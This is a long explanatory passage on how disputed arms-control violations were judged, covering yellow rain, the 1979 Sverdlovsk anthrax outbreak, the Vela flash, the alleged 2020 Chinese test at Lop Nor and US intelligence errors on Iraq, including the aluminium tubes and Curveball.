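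The team did not accuse the Hmong refugees of lying. The refugees had been living under real bombardment, and many sincerely repeated what they had heard. But in November 1985 the team told Washington that the information on Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government never acknowledged this publicly and repeated the charge in its 1987 report on Soviet compliance. Outsiders learned of the team's conclusions from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act.

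### Why some people still defend the charge

Watson and two other intelligence analysts who had worked on the case still stood by it when Tucker interviewed them between 1996 and 2000. Katz and Singer concluded more cautiously, from 8,529 pages of declassified documents, that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons but does not allow a definitive judgement. Katz was then a consultant to the State Department's biological weapons office, and Meselson and Robinson, on the other side, were also parties to the dispute.

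Katz and Singer trust the interviews from before 1983 more than the later ones, because refugees had by then learned the advantages of being a victim. They also found that more than 60 per cent of refugee reports from 1979 to 1982 matched intelligence about battles and flight paths. This match is weaker evidence of chemical attacks than it looks, because people who mistook bee droppings for poison during an air campaign would also have reported attacks at the times and places of air raids. Whatever the refugees' motives, the early interviews also used worse methods than the later ones.

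Their better argument is that bees explain only part of the evidence. Some samples that tested positive contained no pollen, and nobody has suggested that bees caused the reports from Afghanistan. But Robert Gates conceded at his 1991 confirmation hearing as CIA director that the agency's Afghan allegation had been "false", and the positive results depend on the disputed laboratory work. Meselson had at first suggested that mouldy food might have been the source of the toxins in people's bodies. Kucewicz (1985) reported in a Wall Street Journal article, *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone*, that he had sent 13 samples of food and faeces from Thailand for testing and that all were negative. That left laboratory error as the main alternative to an attack.

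Laboratory error is the likelier explanation, because attempts to replicate the findings failed and other evidence that toxin attacks should have left was never found. Despite hundreds of alleged attacks, many of them with rockets, nobody recovered a munition with toxin on it. A retired CIA officer wrote that none of the hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers his station questioned knew anything about such weapons. Meselson and Robinson accept, however, that Vietnamese and Laotian forces may have used riot-control agents such as tear gas, which could account for some of the injuries.

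Other defenders have disputed the standard of proof rather than the facts. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that waiting for scientific certainty would have endangered thousands of lives, and that in intelligence matters "the world is not a courtroom". In O'Neill's terms, Feith thought a missed violation did far more harm than a false accusation. But if the government wanted only to stop possible attacks, it could have announced its suspicions without presenting one unconfirmed test as proof.

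### An epidemic and two explanations

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. People can catch it through the skin or, more rarely, by eating or inhaling the bacterium's spores. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. The Western press reported the outbreak early in 1980, and the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation that year. Articles in Soviet journals attributed the outbreak to contaminated meat from animals south of the city. US agencies concluded that the victims had inhaled spores from a military microbiology facility.

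The Soviet explanation, that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, had some evidence behind it. Anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it. Doctors then thought that inhaled anthrax took two to six days to produce symptoms, so an epidemic lasting about six weeks seemed to fit a continuing supply of bad meat better than a single cloud of spores.

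Meselson, who had helped to discredit the yellow rain charge, took the Soviet account seriously. In 1986 he talked in Moscow with four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak, and in 1988 two of them presented their figures in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 skin infections, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Meselson and three American colleagues thought the doctors' account was plausible but needed more evidence. Scientists had little reason to believe the US government's account instead, given its record on yellow rain.

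From 1990, Russian newspapers carried interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the meat story. In May 1992, a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, but he gave no details. The chairman of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament then said he doubted that the infection had come from the military facility.

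### Following the wind

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, more than 13 years after the outbreak, and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team obtained an official list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. It checked the list against gravestones, notes from 42 autopsies and surviving hospital lists. Team members also interviewed relatives and survivors to learn where each patient had been before falling ill.

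In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) assembled data on 77 patients, 11 of whom survived. They knew both the home and workplace of 66 patients and plotted where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running south from the military facility to the edge of the city.

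Nine patients who lived and normally worked outside the affected part of the city helped date the release. Five of them had attended army reserve classes that began on Monday 2 April next to the facility, and one family's diary confirmed the date. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the city's airport recorded wind blowing along the affected zone only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. For the rest of the month, the wind came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of readings.

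Livestock died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant being Abramovo, 50 kilometres from the facility. Seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered there, but residents reported no human cases. The first animal deaths with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, the day after the first person fell ill, although other records mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March. Contaminated meat would have spread through shops and kitchens, so the cases would not be expected to line up with the wind on a single day.

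The team also had to explain why the epidemic lasted so long. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop, and the most common interval was nine or ten days. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. Some Russian officials objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the facility. The team answered that a cloud widens as it drifts, so it reaches more people at lower doses. The team could not explain why no patient was younger than 24. It estimated from the pattern of deaths that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

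Much of this evidence was testimony, as in the yellow rain case, and some of it concerned events 13 years earlier. It was more reliable than the yellow rain testimony because investigators could choose whom to interview and check the answers against graves, autopsies and weather records that the witnesses didn't control. Investigators couldn't do this in Laos, where the government kept the UN's experts out and refugees chose which samples to bring across the border.

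The map showed where the spores had come from, but not whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention, which permits defensive research. Officials at the facility said they had been developing a vaccine. The bacteria did not settle the matter either. According to the journalist Judith Miller, in *Anthrax Mystery*, geneticists who later sequenced them from preserved tissue found an ordinary strain, similar to those used in vaccines. Insiders supplied the answer, as whistleblowers might in a dispute over AI training. Several senior defectors described a huge biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had continued in violation of the convention. One of them, Kenneth Alibek, had helped to run it until he left for the United States in 1992. When Tucker also asked him about yellow rain, Alibek said he could not imagine large-scale production of mould toxins without his knowing, but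 admitted that he was not familiar with the separate Soviet chemical weapons programme.

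## Two possible nuclear tests: the 1979 Vela flash and the 2020 event in China

In 1979, and again in 2020, instruments picked up a signal that could have come from a secret nuclear test, but nobody found a second signal strong enough to show whether it had. A small test over an empty ocean or under a desert mountain may leave much less evidence than the Sverdlovsk outbreak, where Meselson's team still found graves, a diary and weather records thirteen years later.

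### A double flash over the southern oceans

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and many other countries joined them. American Vela satellites carried light sensors to detect violations. On 22 September 1979 the two sensors on one ten-year-old satellite recorded a double flash. It came from somewhere in a region thousands of kilometres across that included parts of the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans, southern Africa and Antarctica.

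A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice. The first flash comes from the shock wave, which heats the air until it glows. This glowing shell is opaque and hides the hotter gas inside. Within a few thousandths of a second the shell spreads, cools and dims. Then it becomes transparent, and the gas inside shines through in a second, longer flash. The Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before the 1979 one, and other evidence had confirmed that each was a nuclear explosion.

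This time the other evidence was weak. American aircraft sampled the air for radioactive debris and found none. A New Zealand laboratory reported fresh fallout in rainwater, but further tests did not confirm it. The US Naval Research Laboratory concluded in 1980 that underwater sounds recorded that morning were consistent with an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica.

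The missing debris was evidence against a test only to the extent that the aircraft were likely to find debris from one. They could have missed it because the flash suggested a bomb of two or three kilotons at most, the search area was vast, and rain can wash debris out of the air.

### The panel and the intelligence agencies

Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, asked a panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the evidence. The panel reported in May 1980, eight months after the flash. Its main objection was that the brightness readings from the satellite's two sensors differed more for the second flash than they had in earlier explosions. That could happen if the light came from close to the satellite. The panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into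 the sensors. It concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out.

Many intelligence analysts disagreed with the panel. In October 1979 the agencies had high confidence that a low-yield nuclear explosion had taken place, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still favoured that explanation after the panel reported. In a February 1980 diary entry, published thirty years later, Carter wrote that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb at sea near southern Africa.

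Both sides had the same recording. Those who believed it showed a nuclear test gave most weight to the 41 confirmed flashes, while the panel gave more weight to the many unexplained signals the satellites had also recorded over the years, which no one thought were bombs.

In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2017), the physicists Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer argued that the satellite's shape would have carried most meteoroid debris away from the sensors' view, and that the ageing sensors had also given differing readings of confirmed explosions. In a companion article the next year, they added that some Australian sheep had radioactive iodine in their thyroids, which would fit grazing under a fallout plume from the southern Indian Ocean.

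Their work makes a meteoroid explanation less likely and a test more likely. But the supporting traces are weaker than they look when listed together, because investigators searched for anything unusual around that date, and a wide enough search will find something. The best evidence is still the flash itself, which nobody can record again.

### What a finding would have required

To accuse anyone, the Carter administration would have had to decide that the flash was a bomb and then say whose it was, and the light gave no indication of that. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, both parties to the 1963 treaty. Under a 1977 US law, any country other than the recognised nuclear powers that set off a nuclear device would lose most American economic and military aid, unless the President certified that ending the aid would harm American security or efforts to stop the spread of nuclear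 weapons.

Israel was a major recipient of American aid, and Carter had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt only six months before the flash. He was also asking the Senate to approve a new arms treaty with Moscow, and critics of that treaty doubted that the United States could detect cheating. An explosion that the United States could detect but not attribute would have strengthened their case. The White House therefore had reasons to prefer doubt. This does not show that the panel's scientists bent their reasoning to suit the White House, since the technical problem they raised with the sensors was real. The administration never made a finding on whether the flash was a nuclear test.

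### A faint tremor near Lop Nor

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic waves. He mentioned preparations for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons but gave no yield for the 2020 test. The US delegation circulated his speech in a *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*.

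Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A 2019 compliance report had raised concerns about Lop Nor, China's test site in its western desert, without finding a violation. Both countries have signed the 1996 treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force.

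The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. On the day of the speech, it stated that the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time of the alleged test (CTBTO, 2026). Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this statement when he rejected the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). In Beijing, a ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

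On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from Lop Nor, about 450 miles away (NPR, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". The same day the CTBTO (2026) disclosed that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. It could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

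Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned these events eleven days earlier. The organisation's two statements are consistent, because the first covered only signals that looked like a nuclear test. But the first statement addressed yields in the hundreds of tonnes, which DiNanno had not claimed for the 2020 test, and the network can identify explosions only above about 500 tonnes. China was therefore treating a failure to detect a large test as evidence against a small one.

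NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, examined the signal independently. Explosions push outward in all directions and mainly produce compressional waves, which squeeze the rock along their path. Earthquakes happen when rock slides along a fault, and they produce stronger shear waves, which move the rock sideways. NORSAR found strong compressional waves compared with shear waves, as in an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute that the event was a nuclear test.

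The location was also uncertain. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart and, by Osugi's estimate, well over 100 kilometres from the test site. If accurate, those positions would be strong evidence against a test at Lop Nor. But NORSAR said it could not determine the location precisely, so the coordinates are weak evidence either way.

Satellite images did not help determine whether a test took place. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But a test in an existing tunnel might cause no change visible from above, and the site is large enough that China could have tested in another part of it.

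### Why the signal stays ambiguous

Seismic stations constantly record background motion from sources such as wind, waves and machinery, and a detector has to pick out signals from this noise. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes the standard method, which compares the average signal over a short window with the average over a long one and reports an arrival when the ratio passes a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches fainter events but also produces more false alarms.

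An event can be strong enough to detect but too weak to identify. To locate an event accurately, seismologists need clear signals at several stations. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, they need to measure its shear waves, which noise may hide even when the compressional waves are visible. The 500-tonne figure is the CTBTO's threshold for identifying a test, and smaller events can still show up in its data.

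Better data processing can reveal smaller events. Kitov looked for weak signals whose shape matched recordings of known events, a technique that can find events about ten times smaller than the standard method can. He applied it to the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020, over an area roughly 750 kilometres across. The CTBTO's reviewed catalogue listed only one event there, which was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov's program found 30, including 12 on 22 June, and most appeared to come from mining and other industry. No analyst had checked them, and he did not single out the 9:18 signal. But if small tremors are that common in the region, one on a particular day is weak evidence of a nuclear test.

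The technique works best when the new event lies within a few kilometres of the old one, so recordings of China's past tests could be useful. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought such recordings might let the network detect new explosions of a few tons or less. A close match would place the 2020 event at the test site but would not by itself prove that the event was nuclear.

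A simple model shows what a weak signal costs. Suppose that the ratio of compressional to shear waves differs by an amount *d* between the average explosion and the average earthquake, and that readings scatter around each average in a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. For a reading exactly at the explosion average,

likelihood ratio = e^(d²/2σ²)

At a good station, where *d* is three times *σ*, the likelihood ratio is 90. If noise makes the scatter three times wider, the ratio falls to about 1.6. A government that had put the chance of a test at 10 per cent would raise it to 91 per cent in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. Nine independent noisy stations, all giving that reading, would together provide as much evidence as the good station, but reading one noisy recording nine times would not.

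A stronger tremor on 27 February 2022, about 25 kilometres from the test tunnels, was much easier to explain. Stations in Central Asia and as far away as Alaska recorded it. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* reconstructs how the rock moved, along a fault 20 to 25 kilometres down, and concludes that the cause was natural.

Decoupling also leaves the size of any explosion unknown. Osugi reports NORSAR's estimate that the 2020 signal corresponded to 3 to 15 tonnes of explosive. The table shows that estimate multiplied by the reductions that Kitov and Liang report for different kinds of cavity.

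| Where the explosion took place | Reduction in apparent yield | Implied yield, in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Solid rock, no cavity | None | 3–15 |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 times | 15–150 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 times | 60–600 |
| Large cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 1,050 |

Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor suited to decoupling because it is a salt lake. Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, where decoupling works less well. Kitov adds that gas can leak through cracks in such rock. As of March 2026, Osugi had seen no announcement that anyone had detected radioactive material from a test.

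The yield also matters for judging how much harm a test would have done. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that tests below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. The seismic signal is consistent with a yield in either range.

### Five and a half years to an accusation

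The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after the event. It has not disclosed when its analysts first noticed the signal or became confident in their explanation, so it is not known how long the analysis took. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that new evidence may have arrived in the meantime. Between 2021 and 2023 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to learn how to recognise hidden nuclear tests, and the results may have helped its analysts reinterpret older data.

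Politics could also explain why Washington published the claim in 2026, whether or not the claim is true. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno made the accusation while explaining that phrase, one day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired.

PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the test. The German institute SWP, in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, accepted that the seismic evidence was inconclusive but urged Berlin to take the charge seriously, partly because Beijing had not given a convincing alternative explanation. The lack of an explanation is a weaker argument here than it was at Krasnoyarsk, because Moscow must have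 known why it had built an enormous radar, whereas an innocent Chinese government might not know what caused a tiny tremor in the desert. China could still have offered its own seismic records or a visit to the site.

UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban?* cites a 9 March Washington Post report that American intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very low-yield tests at Lop Nor. If the agencies have evidence from several tests, their case may be much stronger than the public one, but outsiders cannot check it.

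The United States is still trying to improve its detection methods. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* describes a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026, which officials said would help them detect decoupled (muffled) nuclear tests. The results may give analysts a better idea of the signal a muffled explosion should produce, but analysts will still have to compare it with the weak signal from June 2020.

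## Iraq, 1991 to 2004: a weapons programme missed, then one wrongly found

The Vela flash and the Lop Nor tremor each gave analysts one faint signal. American intelligence agencies had far more material on Iraq, collected over more than a decade, but they still missed most of its nuclear weapons programme before 1991. In October 2002 they reported a nuclear weapons programme that did not exist, partly because they were determined not to be fooled again.

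The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq (2005) is the fullest account of both mistakes. President George W. Bush appointed the commission in 2004, under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge.

### What turned up after the 1991 war

Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They made this judgement because they had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme.

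After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, UNSCOM, handled the rest. In June, IAEA inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries hurrying large equipment away from them while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment came from calutrons, machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and later abandoned them as inefficient, so few analysts had been looking for them. Iraq had also built four experimental gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed.

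Iraq had started formal work on enrichment soon after its war with Iran began in 1980. The work went undetected for about ten years and was discovered only because Iraq lost a war fought for other reasons.

The agencies had also underestimated the biological programme. Before the war they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of germ agents. In 1995, after UNSCOM confronted Iraq with records of suspicious imports and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected, Iraq admitted to making 30,165 litres.

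Kamil had run the concealment effort himself, ordering officials to collect and hide incriminating documents and equipment. But by the time he defected, there was much less to hide. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to search the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons work in 1991 and probably destroyed its germ weapons in 1991 and 1992. Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, without inspectors, so it could not later prove that they were gone, and its efforts to hide the remains of the old programme looked much like efforts to hide a live one.

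### India's night shift

India surprised the agencies again in 1998. In December 1995 American satellites had photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Indian officials a photograph, and no test followed. The warning worked, but Indian engineers also learned from it what the satellites could detect.

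When India's new government ordered nuclear tests in the spring of 1998, the engineers worked mostly at night and returned heavy machinery to its usual parking places before dawn. Scientists visiting the site wore army uniforms. India set off three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May, and officials in Washington learned of the first tests from the Indian prime minister's announcement.

India had broken no treaty, since it had refused to sign the test ban. But it had shown that a country could prepare a nuclear test without being caught by the best satellites in the world. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the American inquiry, found that hiding only partly explained why the preparations were missed. The new governing party had campaigned on making India a nuclear power, but American analysts had assumed that, once in office, it would be as cautious as a Western government. Jeremiah wanted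 the agencies to bring in outsiders to challenge such assumptions.

The inquiry therefore offered two lessons, that a site that looks inactive may be in use and that analysts should question their assumptions. Analysts working on Iraq acted only on the first. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' joint judgements, later observed that in 2002 these analysts feared another surprise like the one in 1991.

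### Defences against hiding

Intelligence officers call hiding a programme "denial" and planting a false picture of it "deception". Both are common, and the agencies already had ways to deal with them.

One safeguard is to collect information through channels that do not depend on each other, such as satellite photographs, intercepted messages, trade records and informants. If a government has a 60 per cent chance of hiding its work from any one of three channels, it has a 22 per cent chance of hiding it from all three if they are independent. But the WMD Commission warned that allied intelligence services often share reports without identifying the informant, so several services can repeat the same person's story and appear to confirm one another. Even inside the CIA, analysts often could not tell whether a series of reports came from one informant or several.

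Intelligence officers also need to validate their sources, which means establishing whether an informant had access to what he describes, testing his reliability and motives, and making sure that no hostile service controls him. An analyst at a desk can judge whether a story is technically plausible, but a good liar can tell a plausible story.

Other methods test the analysts' own thinking. In a key-assumptions check, they write down everything their conclusion takes for granted and ask what would follow if each item were false. On Iraq, the assumption that most needed checking was that Saddam would never give up his weapons. A red team is a group assigned to argue against the prevailing view. The Commission wanted the agencies to set up red teams. But it noted that in the 1970s, when outsiders known as "Team B" reassessed Soviet power, they had argued only that the threat was greater than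 the agencies thought. A red team that did the same on Iraq would have made the mistake worse.

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described another method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. People tend to choose the explanation they find most likely and then look for evidence that fits it. Heuer asked analysts to list all the reasonable explanations first, then use a table to judge how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits all the explanations equally well doesn't help analysts choose between them. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.

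### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. They obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors, the spinning parts of gas centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were more likely bodies for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

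The evidence that the agencies had, or could easily have obtained, before the war makes a small matrix.

| Evidence | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong 7075-T6 alloy | Fits | Fits: Iraq had declared in 1996 that its rockets used it |
| Exactly the same dimensions as the Nasser 81's tubes | An odd coincidence, unless Iraq copied them as a cover | Fits |
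| Narrow, with thick walls | Fits badly: a poor design for enrichment | Fits |
| Enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges | Fits badly: no country seeking a first bomb had run so many | Fits |
| Very tight manufacturing tolerances | Fits partly: looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges needed | Fits partly: tighter than a rocket seems to need |
| Price of up to $17.50 each | Fits | Fits: an American firm quoted $19.27 without the tight tolerances |
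| Iraq's statement that they were for rockets | Fits, as a cover story | Fits |

The alloy, the price and Iraq's statement barely help distinguish between the two explanations, and the tolerances help only slightly more. Yet the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency relied heavily on the alloy, the price and the tolerances when they argued that the tubes were too good for rockets. All the rows that do distinguish between the explanations favour rockets.

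The CIA had a reasonable answer to the objection that the tubes were narrow and thick-walled. Its analysts pointed out that the only centrifuges Iraq had built successfully without much foreign help used old designs with aluminium rotors, and that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best. The Commission accepted that it was harder to judge whether the tubes suited centrifuges than whether they suited rockets.

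The matching dimensions were harder to explain away. Suppose an analyst began by thinking a centrifuge programme four times as likely as a rocket order, which is a probability of 80 per cent. If a centrifuge designer would arrive at exactly the rocket's dimensions only once in 20 times, the match cuts that probability to about 17 per cent. If the chance of a match was instead one in four, because Iraq might well have copied the rocket as a disguise, the probability falls to 50 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but even an analyst who gave a lot of weight to deception should have ended up in serious doubt. The CIA instead told policymakers that the tubes were "compelling evidence" of a revived programme.

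A matrix can mislead if its entries are wrong. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on foreign conventional weapons, advised that the tubes made poor rocket bodies, which made CIA analysts more confident. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them within the government in August 2001. An honest analyst relying on the centre's advice would have wrongly marked the tubes as a bad fit for rockets. Filling in the matrix would still have shown which facts mattered most, and those facts were easy to check. One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket on which the Nasser 81 was based. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

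After the war the Iraq Survey Group found that rockets best explained Iraq's purchase of the tubes, though some details still puzzled it. Iraq had been accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories for the same rockets, so it was unclear why it wanted such precise ones from abroad. The investigators concluded that engineers had tightened the specifications to fix inaccurate rockets quickly and to look busy in front of a boss they feared, which no intelligence agency could have been expected to guess.

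### Three weeks to write an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. Writing one on a subject like Iraq's weapons normally takes several months, and the agencies take at least a month to review a finished draft. On 9 September 2002 Senator Richard Durbin asked for an estimate on Iraq within three weeks. The chairman of the Senate intelligence committee had sent a request in July, but the CIA's office for dealing with Congress had not passed it on.

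The agencies argued over the text in one long session instead of several rounds. The interagency committee of nuclear experts had tried several times to meet about the tubes beforehand but never did. In early October the agencies published the text, which was 90 pages long, about twice the usual length. Most of them judged, with "moderate confidence", that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a bomb before 2010 if nobody stopped it. They had "high confidence" that it held biological weapons, and they estimated its chemical stockpile at between 100 and 500 tonnes.

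Officials who worked on the estimate told the Commission that the rush had probably not changed its main judgements. They are likely to be right, because the CIA and the Energy Department had been arguing about the tubes for well over a year without reaching agreement. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the disputed facts, which the CIA had just declined to do.

The State Department's intelligence bureau was the only agency that disputed the nuclear judgement, seeing at most a limited effort. The Energy Department agreed with it about the tubes but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, citing attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of former nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA said it would not have reached the nuclear judgement without the tubes.

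So the majority agreed on the conclusion for incompatible reasons. Anyone who accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the CIA's view that the other evidence proved little would have had no grounds for the conclusion. Readers could not tell this from the phrase "most agencies". An Energy Department analyst later admitted to the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding. The Air Force's intelligence staff also dissented, correctly, from the judgement that Iraq's small drones were meant to spread germs.

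The figures on chemical weapons rested on a series of inferences. Iraq had never fully accounted for its old stocks, so analysts assumed that it still had them. Satellite photographs then showed lorries moving at ammunition depots. Analysts took the lorries to be carrying chemical weapons and judged that Iraq had added much of its stockpile in the past year. They did not know that the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, so some of the apparent increase in activity came from taking more photographs. One senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq had little chemical programme at all, until reports about its germ weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon would hide the other.

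The estimate did contain warnings, including an admission on page 13 that the agencies knew even less about the state of Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 war. The public got a shorter version without many of the qualifications. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two and found that the words "we judge" and "we assess" had disappeared from five of the main findings, so that opinions read as facts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the Senate intelligence committee concluded that this had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgements themselves. However, the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (2008) documents that officials had drafted a public paper on Iraq's weapons before senators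 asked for the estimate.

### Curveball

The judgement about germ weapons depended almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany and was known to American officials by the code name "Curveball". Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of his claims. He said Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories and that he had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers.

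German intelligence questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. The Defense Intelligence Agency's officers saw their role as passing on his reports and did not try to validate him, which they considered the analysts' job. The analysts believed him because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound, and because mobile laboratories would explain why inspectors had never found any. But a trained engineer could have invented such details, and some were available in published sources, so they were only weak evidence that he was telling the truth.

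Doubts about Curveball came up several times before the war. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noticed that satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories used. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators. That autumn, over lunch, a German representative warned a CIA division chief that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The representative added that his service would deny this if asked officially.

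The CIA held a heated meeting about Curveball's reliability on 19 December 2002. An operations officer argued that nobody had checked Curveball and that his reporting had become less useful once he had the right to stay. An analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed and that another source supported it. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst, and his written summary played down the doubts.

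The division chief told the Commission that he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before Secretary of State Colin Powell spoke to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, and that he had raised the problem with the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet both said they did not remember any such warning. Powell had spent days at CIA headquarters removing weak claims from his speech, but nobody told him about the problem with Curveball.

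The estimate cited several sources for the laboratories, but the others added little. Two of them gave one report each, and one of those two later withdrew his story. The third, linked to an Iraqi exile group, had been officially labelled a fabricator in May 2002. The Defense Intelligence Agency had sent out a notice about him but had not attached it to his original report, so analysts forgot the notice or never knew of it. His claim went into both the estimate and Powell's speech.

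Curveball's lie went uncorrected for more than a year after the invasion. Soldiers found two suspicious trailers in April and May 2003, and Curveball said he recognised parts of them, but the Iraq Survey Group found that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Iraqis he had named as colleagues did not know him. He had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme began, and travel records showed that he was abroad when the supposed accident happened. By the end of October 2003, the CIA analysts investigating in Iraq thought his story was entirely false. The agency did not question him until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports in May, more than four years after the first one.

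### What inspectors reported before the war

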